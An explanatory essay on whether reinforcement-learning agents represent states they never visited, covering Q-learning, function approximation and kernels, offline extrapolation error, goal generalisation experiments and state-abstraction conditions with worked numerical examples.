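# Whether reinforcement-learning agents represent states they have never visited

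## States, visits and what it means to represent one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Researchers have trained backgammon programs, juggling robots and lift controllers this way.

A trained agent will usually act even in a situation it never met during training, and often sensibly. One might say that the agent represents the new situation, knows what to do there, or even believes something about it. These are different claims, and evidence for one may not support another. Distinguishing them requires a clear idea of what a state is, what counts as visiting one, and what the agent stores after a visit.

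### States, actions and rewards

Tic-tac-toe is enough to show how reinforcement learning works, and Aronowitz uses it to introduce the subject to philosophers in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*. At each turn, the agent faces a board and puts an O in an empty square, the opponent answers with an X, and the agent faces a new board. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

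The mathematical form of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (here, boards with O to move), a set of actions (the empty squares), a reward function, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent's habits are part of the transition function. "Markov" means that the current state and action must contain everything that helps to predict the next state and reward, so how the agent reached the current state makes no difference. A state must therefore describe the agent's situation at one moment fully enough to predict what each action will lead to. Even in tic-tac-toe, the board alone may not be enough. Aronowitz points out that players tend to take more risks when they are ahead overall, and against such an opponent the state must also include the running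 score.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The value of a state is the total future reward to expect from it under a given policy, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … )

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step from s, r₁ is the reward for the next step, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and slightly less, 0.84, to one that needs 17.

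Nobody gives the agent these values. One standard way to learn them is Q-learning, which keeps a number Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action: an estimate of the value of taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent has a small record (it was in s, did a, received r, landed in s′) and corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

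The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose every entry starts at 0, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. In one game the agent reaches board B, which has two Os in the top row and an empty top right corner. It fills the corner and wins, which ends the game with a reward of 1, so the entry for that move on B rises from 0 to 0.5. In a later game the agent makes a move and the opponent's reply produces B again. The agent's move earned no reward, but the highest entry on B is now 0.5, so the entry for the move that led there rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Over many games, wins raise the entries for earlier and earlier moves, back towards the opening.

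An unvisited state is one that never occurred in the agent's training experience. Suppose the mirror image of B, with the top left corner empty, is such a state. A child who had learned to win from B would also win from its mirror image, but in the table every entry for the mirror image is still 0. Because 0 is also the correct entry for a move that leads to a certain draw, a 0 alone does not distinguish an untouched entry from a well-tested one.

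Q-learning's convergence guarantee does not show whether an agent represents states it has never visited, because it covers only visited states. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, reports that Q-learning converges on the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The survey also gives a reason not to read too much into an agent's outputs. It compares three learning algorithms on a grid world of 3,277 states. To encourage exploration, the programmers had all three treat any unvisited state as a goal until the agent reached it. Each agent therefore had an optimistic estimate for every state it had never seen that did not come from experience.

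### Agents with and without a model

Q-learning is a model-free method. A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly and has no component for predicting what follows an action. A Q-learning table may rate the corner move on a given board at 0.5, but it doesn't record which board comes next. A model-based agent has a component that predicts next states or rewards, and it uses those predictions to choose actions. Both terms describe the agent's design, not what a large network comes to contain during training, which may differ from what its builders intended.

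Richard Sutton's Dyna, one of the algorithms in the grid-world comparison, builds a model by counting what followed each action in each state. After every real step, it also picks a batch of other state-action pairs at random and updates their entries from the counts, without the agent having to return to those states. On the grid, Dyna needed 62,000 steps of experience and Q-learning, which has no model, needed 531,000. Dyna used roughly six times as much computation. It has no counts to draw on, however, for an action the agent has never tried.

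### What the agent sees

So far the agent has been able to see the whole board, but often it cannot. An observation is what the agent's inputs show of the state, which may be only part of it. Murphy distinguishes the state of the world, the observation, and the agent's internal state, which the agent updates as observations come in. In a maze, for example, a picture of a door may fit many locations, each of which calls for a different action.

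Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent that must get from an office to a printer. On the way, it can end up in either of two places that both look like "hall" but require opposite moves. If it always responds to "hall" in the same way, it never gets out of one of them, so its average journey is infinitely long. Without memory, the best it can do is choose at random, going east with a probability of about 0.6 and west otherwise. With memory, it can tell the halls apart by how it got there.

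The same holds over time as well as space. *Uncovering the ‘state’*, a review for neuroscientists by Langdon, Song and Niv, gives the example of an animal that sees a green or red light and then, after a delay, a lever. Pressing the lever brings the reward if the light was green, and leaving it alone brings the reward if the light was red. The lever looks identical on every trial, yet there are two states, and an animal that does well must keep some internal record of the light's colour. In engineering, one such record is a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history so far. This is called a "belief state", an unfortunate term here because having one does not settle whether the agent has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

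Counting an agent's visits to a state is harder than it seems. A corridor that looks familiar may be one the agent has never entered, and sensor noise can make a corridor it has already visited look new. How familiar an input looks is therefore only weak evidence of whether the agent has visited the state.

Whether an agent has visited a state also depends on how finely states are divided. Langdon and colleagues observe that no two presentations of a light are identical; at the very least, a different history precedes each. An agent that treated every presentation as a separate state would never return to any state, and could never reuse what it had learned. How alike two experiences must be to count as the same state determines how widely the agent can apply its learning. Aronowitz further argues that the division into states can belong to the agent instead of the environment. When two friends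 play tic-tac-toe, the experienced one may attend to the position and the overall score, while the novice attends to the position, the lighting and her opponent's wince. They might therefore disagree about whether the present state is new.

The sensible approach is to count visits by the states of the environment, divided as finely as prediction requires, and then ask separately which of those states the agent treats alike. Counting by the agent's own division would make the question about unvisited states trivial, because an agent that lumped all situations together would have visited everything after one step. Whoever defines the environment's states has to do so carefully, since mistakes will carry over into the list of unvisited ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, lists poor state design and partial observability among the things that break the assumptions of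 an MDP.

### Why most states go unvisited

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that a program can visit every reachable position in an afternoon. Each of the nine squares holds X, O or nothing, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, most of which cannot arise in play.

Tesauro (1995) estimates in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that backgammon has more than 10²⁰ states. TD-Gammon, the program he built to play it, learned by playing against itself. The version that came within a point of a former world champion over 40 games had trained on 1.5 million games. At the normal length of 50 to 60 moves per game, it would have seen at most 90 million positions in training, or about one in a trillion of those that exist. Early in training, when both sides moved at random, games could run to hundreds or thousands of moves, but even if every game had lasted 1,000 moves, the share would be only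 one in some 67 billion. Most of the 10²⁰ positions would never come up between competent players, so the program had seen a larger share of the positions that do. Still, within a few moves of the opening it must routinely have faced boards that were new to it, and it played them at the level of the best humans.

The problem is worse in physical tasks. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a two-armed robot that learned to juggle a "devil stick", a tapered stick that two hand-held sticks knock back and forth. Six continuously varying numbers describe the state, so the robot essentially never encounters exactly the same state twice. Even with rounding, a table of states would be too large to fill by experience. If each of the six ranges were divided into 100 intervals, the table would have 10¹² cells, and at five decisions a second the robot would need more than 6,000 years to visit each one once.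 Yet it kept the stick up for hundreds of hits after about 40 attempts.

The survey argues against tables because they need an impractical amount of memory outside very small environments and use experience inefficiently. In a large, smooth space, similar states can be expected to have similar values and similar best actions, so there should be something more compact than a table that lets the agent apply what it learns in one state to neighbouring states. Generalisation is the effect of training in some states on the agent's outputs in others. It is usually achieved through function approximation, which computes values or actions from features of the state using a formula with adjustable parameters. The juggling robot used such a method to model how the stick moves, and the survey describes this model as "generalized to unvisited states", a phrase that was already routine in 1996.

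Murphy distinguishes generalisation to unvisited states within one environment from generalisation across environments, as when a video game generates a new level for every episode. A new level has new transition or reward rules as well as new states. An agent can cope with unvisited parts of a familiar maze and still fail in a new one.

### Three things the claim can mean

Someone who has never been to Lisbon might manage perfectly well if dropped there. She can also sit at home and wonder whether it is raining in Lisbon. These are different abilities, and "the agent represents the unvisited state" slides between them. It can mean at least three things:

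1. The agent produces a suitable output when placed in the state.
2. When the agent is in the state, something inside it stands for that situation.
3. Something inside the agent can stand for that state while the agent is elsewhere.

A program can produce a suitable output for a state without representing that state. One that takes the centre square whenever it is free will make a decent move on hundreds of boards it has never encountered, even though nothing inside it distinguishes those boards from one another. The optimistic value that the programmers gave every state in the grid world was also an output of this kind, and it was sometimes right.

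By "representing a state", neuroscientists usually mean having an internal stand-in for the present situation. Langdon and colleagues call an internal representation of the agent's current state a critical requirement of reinforcement learning. In a network, the candidate would be a pattern of activity that arises when O can complete a row, including on boards the network has never seen, and that guides its move. The network can have such a pattern and still move badly if its later layers misuse it. Theories of content, which try to explain what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another, address whether the pattern is about the threat or merely correlates with it.

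To represent a state it is not in, an agent needs more than high values. Suppose an agent in a corridor has an entry of 0.81 for the action "left". With γ at 0.9, that fits a reward of 1 two steps further on, in a room the agent has never entered, but it fits countless other futures equally well. The room may explain why the number is correct even if nothing in the agent represents the room. The prediction function in Murphy's general scheme is a better candidate. The agent uses it to compute its next internal state from its present one and an intended action, before the observation arrives. If that works for an action leading somewhere new, the agent has an internal state about a place it is not in.

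TD-Gammon is a borderline case. Before each move, the program lists the boards that its legal moves would produce, and the network scores each one. Many of these boards must never have appeared in a training game, and none is the board currently in play. The program as a whole therefore does evaluate unvisited states while in a different state. But it generates those boards from the rules of backgammon, which Tesauro programmed in, and the network only responds to each board as if it were the current one. Whether TD-Gammon counts as representing unvisited states depends on whether "the agent" means the program or the network, and anyone who claims that it does should specify which they mean.

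Believing or knowing something about a room takes more than representing the room. An agent may have an internal state that stands for the room on the left, but to believe that the room is empty, it must also take it to be empty. To know this, it must at least also be right, and not by luck.

The first questions are therefore what the agent computes in the unvisited state, which states it treats as the same, whether the result is accurate by a stated standard, and how the agent behaves in states withheld from training. The next are what happens inside the network, how far the agent's model extends if it has one, and what the agent's internal states are about. Questions about belief and knowledge come last.

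## Work out what the agent computes for an unvisited state

Anyone with an agent's formula and training data can calculate its output in an unvisited state. In a small problem, this takes a few minutes by hand. It is worth doing because agents with exactly the same experience can produce very different outputs for the same unvisited state.

### Six cells in a row

Six cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 6 from the left. The agent always moves right. Leaving cell 6 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and no other move is rewarded. With a discount of 0.9, cell 6 is worth 1, cell 5 is worth 0.9, and so on down to 0.656 for cell 2 and 0.590 for cell 1. Every training episode starts in one of cells 3 to 6, so the agent never visits cells 1 and 2 during training.

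Four learners now estimate the values from the agent's observed returns. A return is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed a visit. Each learner fits its formula to cells 3 to 6 by minimizing the squared error, with equal weight for each cell. Nothing in this world is random, so the training data contain no noise.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
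| True value | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Cells 1 to 3 grouped | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Straight line in the cell number | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.724 | 0.815 | 0.905 | 0.995 |
| The feature 0.9^(6−s) | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

The table still holds its initial 0 for cells 1 and 2, just as the tic-tac-toe table did for the mirror image of board B.

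The second learner keeps a single entry for cells 1 to 3 and separate entries for the rest. Only cell 3 supplies data to the shared entry, so cells 1 and 2 both get cell 3's value of 0.729.

The best-fitting straight line is 0.4534 + 0.0903s, where s is the cell number. Its error is at most 0.005 on the visited cells, but 0.022 at cell 2 and 0.047 at cell 1. If we add seven more cells on the left, the line gives the farthest one a negative value, even though the world has no negative rewards and the true value there is 0.28.

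The last learner multiplies one adjustable weight by the feature 0.9^(6−s). The best weight is 1, which makes the learner's answer for cell 2 exactly right.

All four formulas fit the visited cells to within 0.005, so the training data give almost no reason to prefer one to another. But their values for cell 2 range from 0 to 0.729, because each formula builds in a different assumption about how similar the cells are. The table treats every cell as unrelated to the others, and the grouped version treats cells 1 to 3 as the same cell. In the line, neighbouring cells differ by a constant amount, and in the last formula they differ by a constant ratio. An agent's value for an unvisited state always depends on both the data and an assumption of this kind.

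The fourth agent's answer is perfect largely because whoever wrote its feature already knew the discount and the distance to the exit. The agent learned only the weight from the data. A trap in cell 2 would not change the training data, so it would not change any of the four agents' answers.

The training distribution can matter too. If episodes start equally often in each of the four cells, the agent passes through cell 6 four times as often as cell 3. Fitting the line with each cell weighted by its visits gives cell 2 a value of 0.628 instead of 0.634. The table's answer and the exact answer don't change.

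### How one update reaches other states

Most agents do not solve for the best fit in one go. They adjust their weights a little after each piece of experience. Write v̂(s, w) for the estimated value of state s under the weights w. The standard update is

w ← w + α( target − v̂(s, w) ) ∇v̂(s, w)

The gradient ∇v̂(s, w) gives how much the estimate would change for a small change in each weight. The update therefore makes the largest changes to the weights that affect the estimate most, in the direction that brings the estimate closer to the target.

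In a linear approximator, the estimate is a weighted sum of features, w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …, and the gradient is simply the list of features x(s). One update on state s then changes the estimate for any other state s′ by

α( target − v̂(s, w) ) × x(s)·x(s′)

The last factor is a dot product, which multiplies the two states' features pair by pair and adds the results. It measures how similar the states are. A table is the special case in which each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others. The dot product of two different states is then 0, so updating one state's value never changes another's.

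For the straight line, the features of cell s are 1 and s. If both weights start at 0 and α is 0.01, one update on cell 3 with its observed return of 0.729 raises the estimate for cell 3 to 0.073. It also raises the estimate for cell 2, which the agent has never visited, to 0.051, and the estimate for cell 6 to 0.139. The estimate for cell 6 rises nearly twice as much as the estimate for cell 3 because the dot product of the feature vectors for cells 3 and 6 is 1 + 3 × 6 = 19, while that of cell 3's vector with itself is only 10.

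This oddity comes from the numbering. If position is measured from the middle of the visited cells, making the second feature s − 4.5, the same update on cell 3 raises cell 2 by 0.035 and lowers cell 6 by 0.009. Both versions can represent the same set of lines, and with enough small updates over all four cells both reach the same one, which gives cell 2 a value of 0.634. Until training settles, though, the agent's values depend partly on the programmer's arbitrary choice of how to code the input.

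### Networks that learn their features

In a linear method, a person has to choose the features. A deep network has several layers of simple units, with adjustable weights in every layer, so training changes the features as well. The update rule is the same, but the gradient now covers all the weights. After a small step on state s, the output at s′ changes by roughly α times the error times the dot product of the two gradients, ∇v̂(s)·∇v̂(s′). This dot product is the neural tangent kernel, which takes the place of x(s)·x(s′) in the linear case.

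For very wide networks, the kernel is simple enough to write down. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) extends the theory to Q-learning with changing batches of data. In the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, the kernel stays constant during training. For the paper's fully connected networks, with inputs scaled to length one, it depends only on the angle between two inputs. Because the kernel doesn't depend on rewards, how strongly experience in one state will affect another is fixed before the agent receives any.

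Their formula can be applied to the six cells. If the network has six inputs, one switched on for each cell, the inputs for any two cells are at right angles. A table would share nothing between cells with this coding, but a network with one hidden layer does. Its kernel is 1/(2π), or about 0.16, for two inputs at right angles, against 1 for an input with itself, so an update on cell 3 moves every other cell by 16% as much as it moves cell 3. Trained from an output of zero until it fits cells 3 to 6 exactly, the network gives cells 1 and 2 the same value, 0.370, because both are equally unlike all the visited cells. A changed output for an unvisited state therefore shows that training has influenced it, but the influence can be the same for every unvisited state.

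St-Arnaud and colleagues note that even with a constant kernel, the choice and order of training batches significantly affect the output when training stops at a set time. They also use the formula in a solver that searches all the state-action pairs for ones where the predicted error is large, and the agent explores those. On a deterministic grid, this needed less experience than standard deep Q-learning, which is decent evidence that the theory captures something about small, simple problems. But the features of ordinary-width networks change as they learn, and Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the fixed-kernel analysis leaves this out.

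### Interference, and why value learning weakens it

Researchers call it interference when an update for one state changes the predictions for others. Interference is sometimes a defect, but generalisation depends on it.

Lyle and colleagues prove a version of this for a fixed kernel. When training updates only some states, the estimate for any other state changes at a rate equal to the sum of the errors at the trained states, each multiplied by the kernel between that trained state and the untrained one. If the agent also uses its estimate for an untrained state in the target for a trained one, an error in the first estimate enters the second, and a large kernel between the two states can make learning unstable. Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), treats this conflict between generalisation and stability as one of the main reasons generalisation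 is so hard to understand in deep reinforcement learning.

Using an estimate as part of a target is called bootstrapping. Q-learning and other temporal-difference methods, which learn from the mismatch between successive estimates, do this at every step. Suppose the straight line in the six-cell example starts at zero everywhere and is fitted to r + γv̂(s′) instead of the observed returns. In the first round, the targets for cells 3, 4 and 5 are all 0, because the estimate for the next cell is still 0, and the target for cell 6 is 1. The best-fitting line gives cell 2 a value of −0.5. Refitting to the targets that this line produces gives −0.23, then 0.13, and the value eventually settles at 0.641. This final value is good, even though the early targets were very different from the true values.

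Early rounds of training have no lasting effect on a fitted line, but they may on a deep network. Lyle and colleagues split the error in a table of values into patterns and calculate how fast temporal-difference learning removes each one. A pattern's error shrinks as exp(−t(1 − γλ)), where t is training time and λ is 1 for a pattern that is constant across states and −1 for one that flips sign at every step. With γ at 0.9, the flipping pattern fades 19 times as fast as the constant one, whereas fitting observed returns removes both at the same speed. Temporal-difference learning therefore learns the jagged parts of the value function before the broad trends that a smooth approximator could extend to new states. A network that spends its early training on jagged targets learns to treat states separately.

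Researchers tested this on real networks by taking a batch of recorded steps, making one update on each, and measuring how the predictions for all the others changed. Each update would move only its own entry if the agent behaved like a table, and would move every prediction together if the whole network were a single number. A standard deep Q-network on Atari games began near the single-number extreme. In games with frequent rewards, it had moved well towards table-like behaviour after about five million frames, but without rewards it did not. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically, networks that learned values purely from bootstrapped targets shared less between states, at least early on, than networks trained with policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly towards higher reward.

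*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) had already found a matching correlation. Low interference goes with a larger gap between performance in training situations and in new ones in temporal-difference learning, but with a smaller gap in supervised learning.

These measurements concern states that the agents had visited, and a correlation does not show that weak interference causes the failures elsewhere. The distillation experiment in Lyle and colleagues provides better evidence about the cause. They trained a fresh network to copy a finished agent's policy, so the copy never saw the early targets. On ProcGen levels outside the training set, the copies did as well as the originals or better, and clearly better in five of the games. The copies learned from the original agents' own play, so new data cannot be the only route to better generalisation. The paper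 credits both the absence of the early targets and the fact that the copies' targets stayed fixed throughout training, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

### Untried actions in fixed data

An agent that gathers its own experience can often correct a bad guess by acting on it and seeing what happens. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't do this because it learns from a fixed set of records, such as logs of a robot that someone else controlled.

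Suppose the cells also allow a move to the left, but no record contains one. Moving left from cell 5 is worth 0.729, but the network has no data about that move and happens to output 1.3. Q-learning takes the maximum over actions, so the target for moving right from cell 4 becomes 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 instead of the correct 0.81. The target for cell 3 then becomes 1.053, although nothing in this world can be worth more than 1. An agent that groups cells 1 to 3 will also give 1.053 to cell 2, so the error about an untried action spreads to a state the agent never visited.

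*Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains why such errors tend to be overestimates. Value estimates for untried actions are too high in some cases and too low in others, but taking the maximum selects the high ones, and bootstrapping carries them back to earlier states. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) gives the same account in its background. This is called extrapolation error, and it does not require a neural network. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) defines it for a table of values, as the gap between the true values and those computed by treating every unrecorded action as if it ended the episode and were worth its initial estimate. Reweighting the records cannot correct this error, because there is no record of the missing action to reweight.

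*SMAC* (2026) sorts the usual remedies into training the policy to stay close to the recorded actions, keeping unrecorded actions out of the targets, and lowering the values of unfamiliar actions with a penalty. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests building the targets from actions whose estimates are less uncertain. All of these can work, but they make the agent harder to interpret. When an offline agent gives an unfamiliar action a low value, that value may come entirely from the penalty and carry no information about the action. The optimistic values in the previous section's grid world had the same problem, except that they were high rather than low.

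### Between the data and beyond them

Interpolation means estimating a value between known points, and extrapolation means estimating one outside them. With several inputs, "between" usually means inside the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the known points. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Far enough outside the hull, a ReLU network, which is a common kind, extrapolates in a straight line. Each unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged, so the network's output is made up of flat pieces, and the last piece in any direction continues forever. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) builds on earlier work that established this, and shows that if value estimates are rising at the edge of the data, they keep rising beyond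 it. The action with the highest estimate is then one that nobody has tried.

The paper tested this by learning values from only the recorded actions in each of several standard offline datasets for simulated robots, then searching for the action with the highest estimated value. In the data for a one-legged hopping robot, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62, where 1 is the largest possible, while the actions with the highest estimates averaged 0.95. In three other datasets, the recorded actions averaged between 0.81 and 0.84, and those with the highest estimates averaged 0.98 or 0.99. The true best action is unlikely to be at the extreme of the permitted range in so many tasks. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer and is a common remedy for exploding values, barely changed the figures.

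Multiplying all the rewards by a large constant did help when combined with layer normalisation. This scaling leaves the best policy unchanged, but it affects which features the network learns. To fit large differences in output between nearby inputs, the network has to develop finer features, which make inputs inside and outside the data less similar under the kernel. In a toy problem with two inputs, the gradient at a point on the edge of the data was very similar to gradients far outside it when the scale was 1. At a scale of 100 the similarity was much lower, so updates that raised values inside the data raised values outside it much less. The resulting algorithm, PARS, also penalises impossible actions, typically 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range, to make the estimates slope downwards at the edge of the data.

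The toy problem suggests that the network's estimates outside the data are lower rather than more accurate. The true values form a cone that keeps rising there, so estimates that stay near zero are further from the truth. But an offline agent needs these lower estimates if it is to choose among actions that someone has tried. According to the paper, a network cannot learn the true trend beyond its data, so the goal is to keep estimates there below the best value within the data.

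Batch normalisation, another common component, rescales each unit's activity by its average and spread over a whole batch of examples, so the output for a new input can depend on the other examples in the batch. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) finds that when an agent uses batch normalisation to evaluate its current policy's actions during training, statistics from stored experience can obscure how far the new actions have drifted from the old ones and make their estimated values inaccurate. Anyone who wants the agent's value for an unvisited state should first check whether the network is in training mode, because in that mode the value may change with the rest of the batch.

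Most of this evidence concerns untried actions in states that appear in the data. The same arithmetic applies to unvisited states, since the network takes state and action together as one list of numbers. The remedies work less well there, because an agent can avoid an unfamiliar action by choosing a familiar one but has no familiar alternative once it is in an unfamiliar state.

### Which features carry over

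In a row of cells, there is only one way to be close to cell 3, but one image can resemble another in colour, shape, position or any combination of these. Training data often don't determine which of these similarities matters. For example, if an agent has always received its reward at a red cross, nothing in its training establishes whether a black cross or a red ring is more similar to the red cross.

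Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave 108 agents this choice. Each agent trained for three million steps to find an object of a certain shape and colour in small mazes, using images of the maze as input. Most then trained for another three million steps on a second object. Afterwards the agents faced mazes with two objects, where their training had not determined what they should do. These tests covered all 276 pairings of 24 objects, some with a colour and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

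The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairings, and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Shape usually counted for more than colour, as earlier studies had found for networks that process images through small sliding filters. The rewards had not determined which feature the agents should favour, so the preference came from the network's design.

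Training history also explained part of the agents' preferences. After the second stage, agents still favoured features that had been rewarded in the first, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the new object's other feature gained much less than it would have otherwise, so swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. An agent's most recent task alone is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do in a new state. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts the preferences from the sequence of training tasks, and its adjustable parameters can naturally be interpreted as similarities between features. The experiments used toy mazes and one family of networks, and agents may not rank shape above colour if either changes. The dependence on order is more likely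 to hold elsewhere, because nothing about it is specific to mazes.

Better features cannot help in every case. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has learned long division and then faces a complex navigation task. What it learned may not be relevant, and then no learning algorithm can remove the error, even with unlimited data from the first task. When the new situation shares something with the old, making the agent ignore the rest helps. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, adds an attention mechanism that limits an agent's planning to the parts of the state most relevant to its current intention, and reports significantly better performance outside the training tasks. If an unvisited state differs from a visited one only in the parts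 that the mechanism leaves out, the agent plans the same way in both.

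## Find out which states the agent treats as the same

An agent that ignores part of its input treats all states that differ only in that part as one state. The general name for this is state abstraction: a mapping φ that sends each state s to an internal state φ(s), usually with far fewer internal states than states. All the states that φ sends to the same internal state form a class, and the agent learns about classes. Q-learning needs only a small change, with φ(s) and φ(s′) taking the place of s and s′:

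Q(φ(s), a) ← Q(φ(s), a) + α( r + γ max Q(φ(s′), a′) − Q(φ(s), a) )

Whatever the agent learns about one state in a class applies immediately to the others, including those it has never visited. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives the example of an abstraction that keeps the position and dirtiness of the dishes in a room and ignores the wallpaper. A dishwashing robot with this abstraction doesn't need to learn anything new when the wallpaper changes.

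In a deep network, φ is implicit. Lyle suggests treating the network's internal features as the abstraction and its remaining layers as a value function that takes those features as input. Merging is then a matter of degree, because two different images rarely produce exactly the same features.

### Three grades of sameness

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman classified the conditions under which researchers had proposed merging states. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates the classification and its main theorems. Three of the classification's five grades are enough to show its range.

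The strictest is bisimulation. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, two states s and s′ may share a class only if, for every action a,

r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

and, for every class C, the total probability of landing in C is the same:

Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | s′, a), summing over the states u in C

The two states need not lead to the same next states, only to the same classes with the same probabilities.

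Under a looser condition, two states may share a class if their optimal action values are equal for every action. The optimal action value Q\*(s, a) is the correct value for the Q-learning entry Q(s, a). The loosest condition requires only that the same action be best in both states. Bisimilar states always have equal optimal action values, and states with equal optimal action values always have the same best action, so each condition allows larger classes than the one before. The other two conditions fall in between. One requires equal action values under every policy, and the other requires the same best action with the same value.

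Grouping states into larger classes leaves the agent less to learn, but it can remove the guarantee that the agent will learn an optimal policy. Q-learning converges on a policy that is optimal in the original problem when the states in each class are bisimilar or have equal optimal action values, but it can settle on a suboptimal policy when they share only their best action. A small example shows how this can happen even though the best action is the same throughout each class.

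### Two rooms

A corridor leads to two rooms, a blue one on the left and a green one on the right. Each room has a button. Pressing it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while leaving the room gives no reward and returns the agent to the corridor. With a discount of 0.9, pressing is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0.81, because leaving delays the reward by two steps. The agent has never turned right, so the green room is an unvisited state.

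Here are five versions of this world. They differ only in what happens in the green room, so the agent's training is identical in all of them.

| The green room | Bisimulation | Equal optimal action values | Same best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs only in wall colour | Merge | Merge | Merge |
| Pressing pays nothing at once but leads to a chamber that pays 1.11 | Separate | Merge | Merge |
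| Leaving costs 0.5 | Separate | Separate | Merge |
| Pressing pays 0.85 | Separate | Separate | Merge |
| Pressing springs a trap that costs 1 and ends the episode | Separate | Separate | Separate |

An agent that merges the rooms gives the green room the blue room's values, 1 for pressing and 0.81 for leaving, in all five worlds. Both values are correct in the first two worlds, apart from rounding. In the next two, one value is wrong but pressing is still the best choice. In the last world, the agent presses the button and loses 1.

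The world where the green button gives a reward of 0.85 explains the paradox. Pressing is best in both rooms, so merging them doesn't harm an agent that is already inside one. From the corridor, though, turning left is worth 0.9 and turning right only 0.765. After trying both directions, the agent finds that they lead to the same class, so it gives them the same value. It then has no reason to prefer left, and loses 0.135 whenever it turns right.

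The trap makes colour matter to an agent that has already merged the rooms. With a learning rate of 0.5, one press in the green room lowers the shared entry for pressing from 1 to 0. That is below the 0.81 for leaving, so the agent now leaves the blue room as well, where the button still gives a reward. More experience won't solve this, because one entry cannot be both 1 for the blue room and −1 for the green room. The agent has to split the class. It can learn separate values from its old data only if it stored the raw observations, which include colour, and not just the classes.

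Whether an agent must track a feature can depend on the condition for treating states as the same, even when the feature has no bearing on what the agent should do. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world in which one action changes a colour and carries a larger penalty the higher the colour's number. The best policy never needs this action. If states count as the same only when all their optimal action values match, the agent must still track colour, because the penalty for the useless action depends on it. If states need only share the same best action with the same value, the agent can drop colour and keep its two coordinates. Under the loosest condition it drops one of the coordinates too, and ordinary planning with what remains gives a suboptimal policy.

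Their algorithm for carrying an abstraction over to new tasks is deliberately cautious. It solves a sample of tasks and keeps every feature that at least one of them needed. It discards colour, for example, if colour didn't matter in any of the sampled tasks. They acknowledge that with a small sample, or an unusual new task, the features it keeps may not be enough.

### What a sample can guarantee

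Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, requires an abstraction to leave near-optimal behaviour possible, be efficient to learn, and shorten planning or learning. Exact conditions for merging states are often too strict, because hardly any two states in a large problem have exactly equal values. Abel therefore also studies approximate abstractions, which merge states that are similar enough, with a known limit on the loss in value.

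However, matching states by closeness does not always divide them into separate classes. With a tolerance of 0.1, a state worth 0.70 matches one worth 0.78, which matches one worth 0.86, but the first and last do not match. Sorting values into fixed intervals avoids this problem but separates some states whose values are very close. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* calls abstractions without this problem transitive and shows that the best one can be computed efficiently. It also introduces probably approximately correct (PAC) abstractions, which come with a guarantee over a distribution of tasks.

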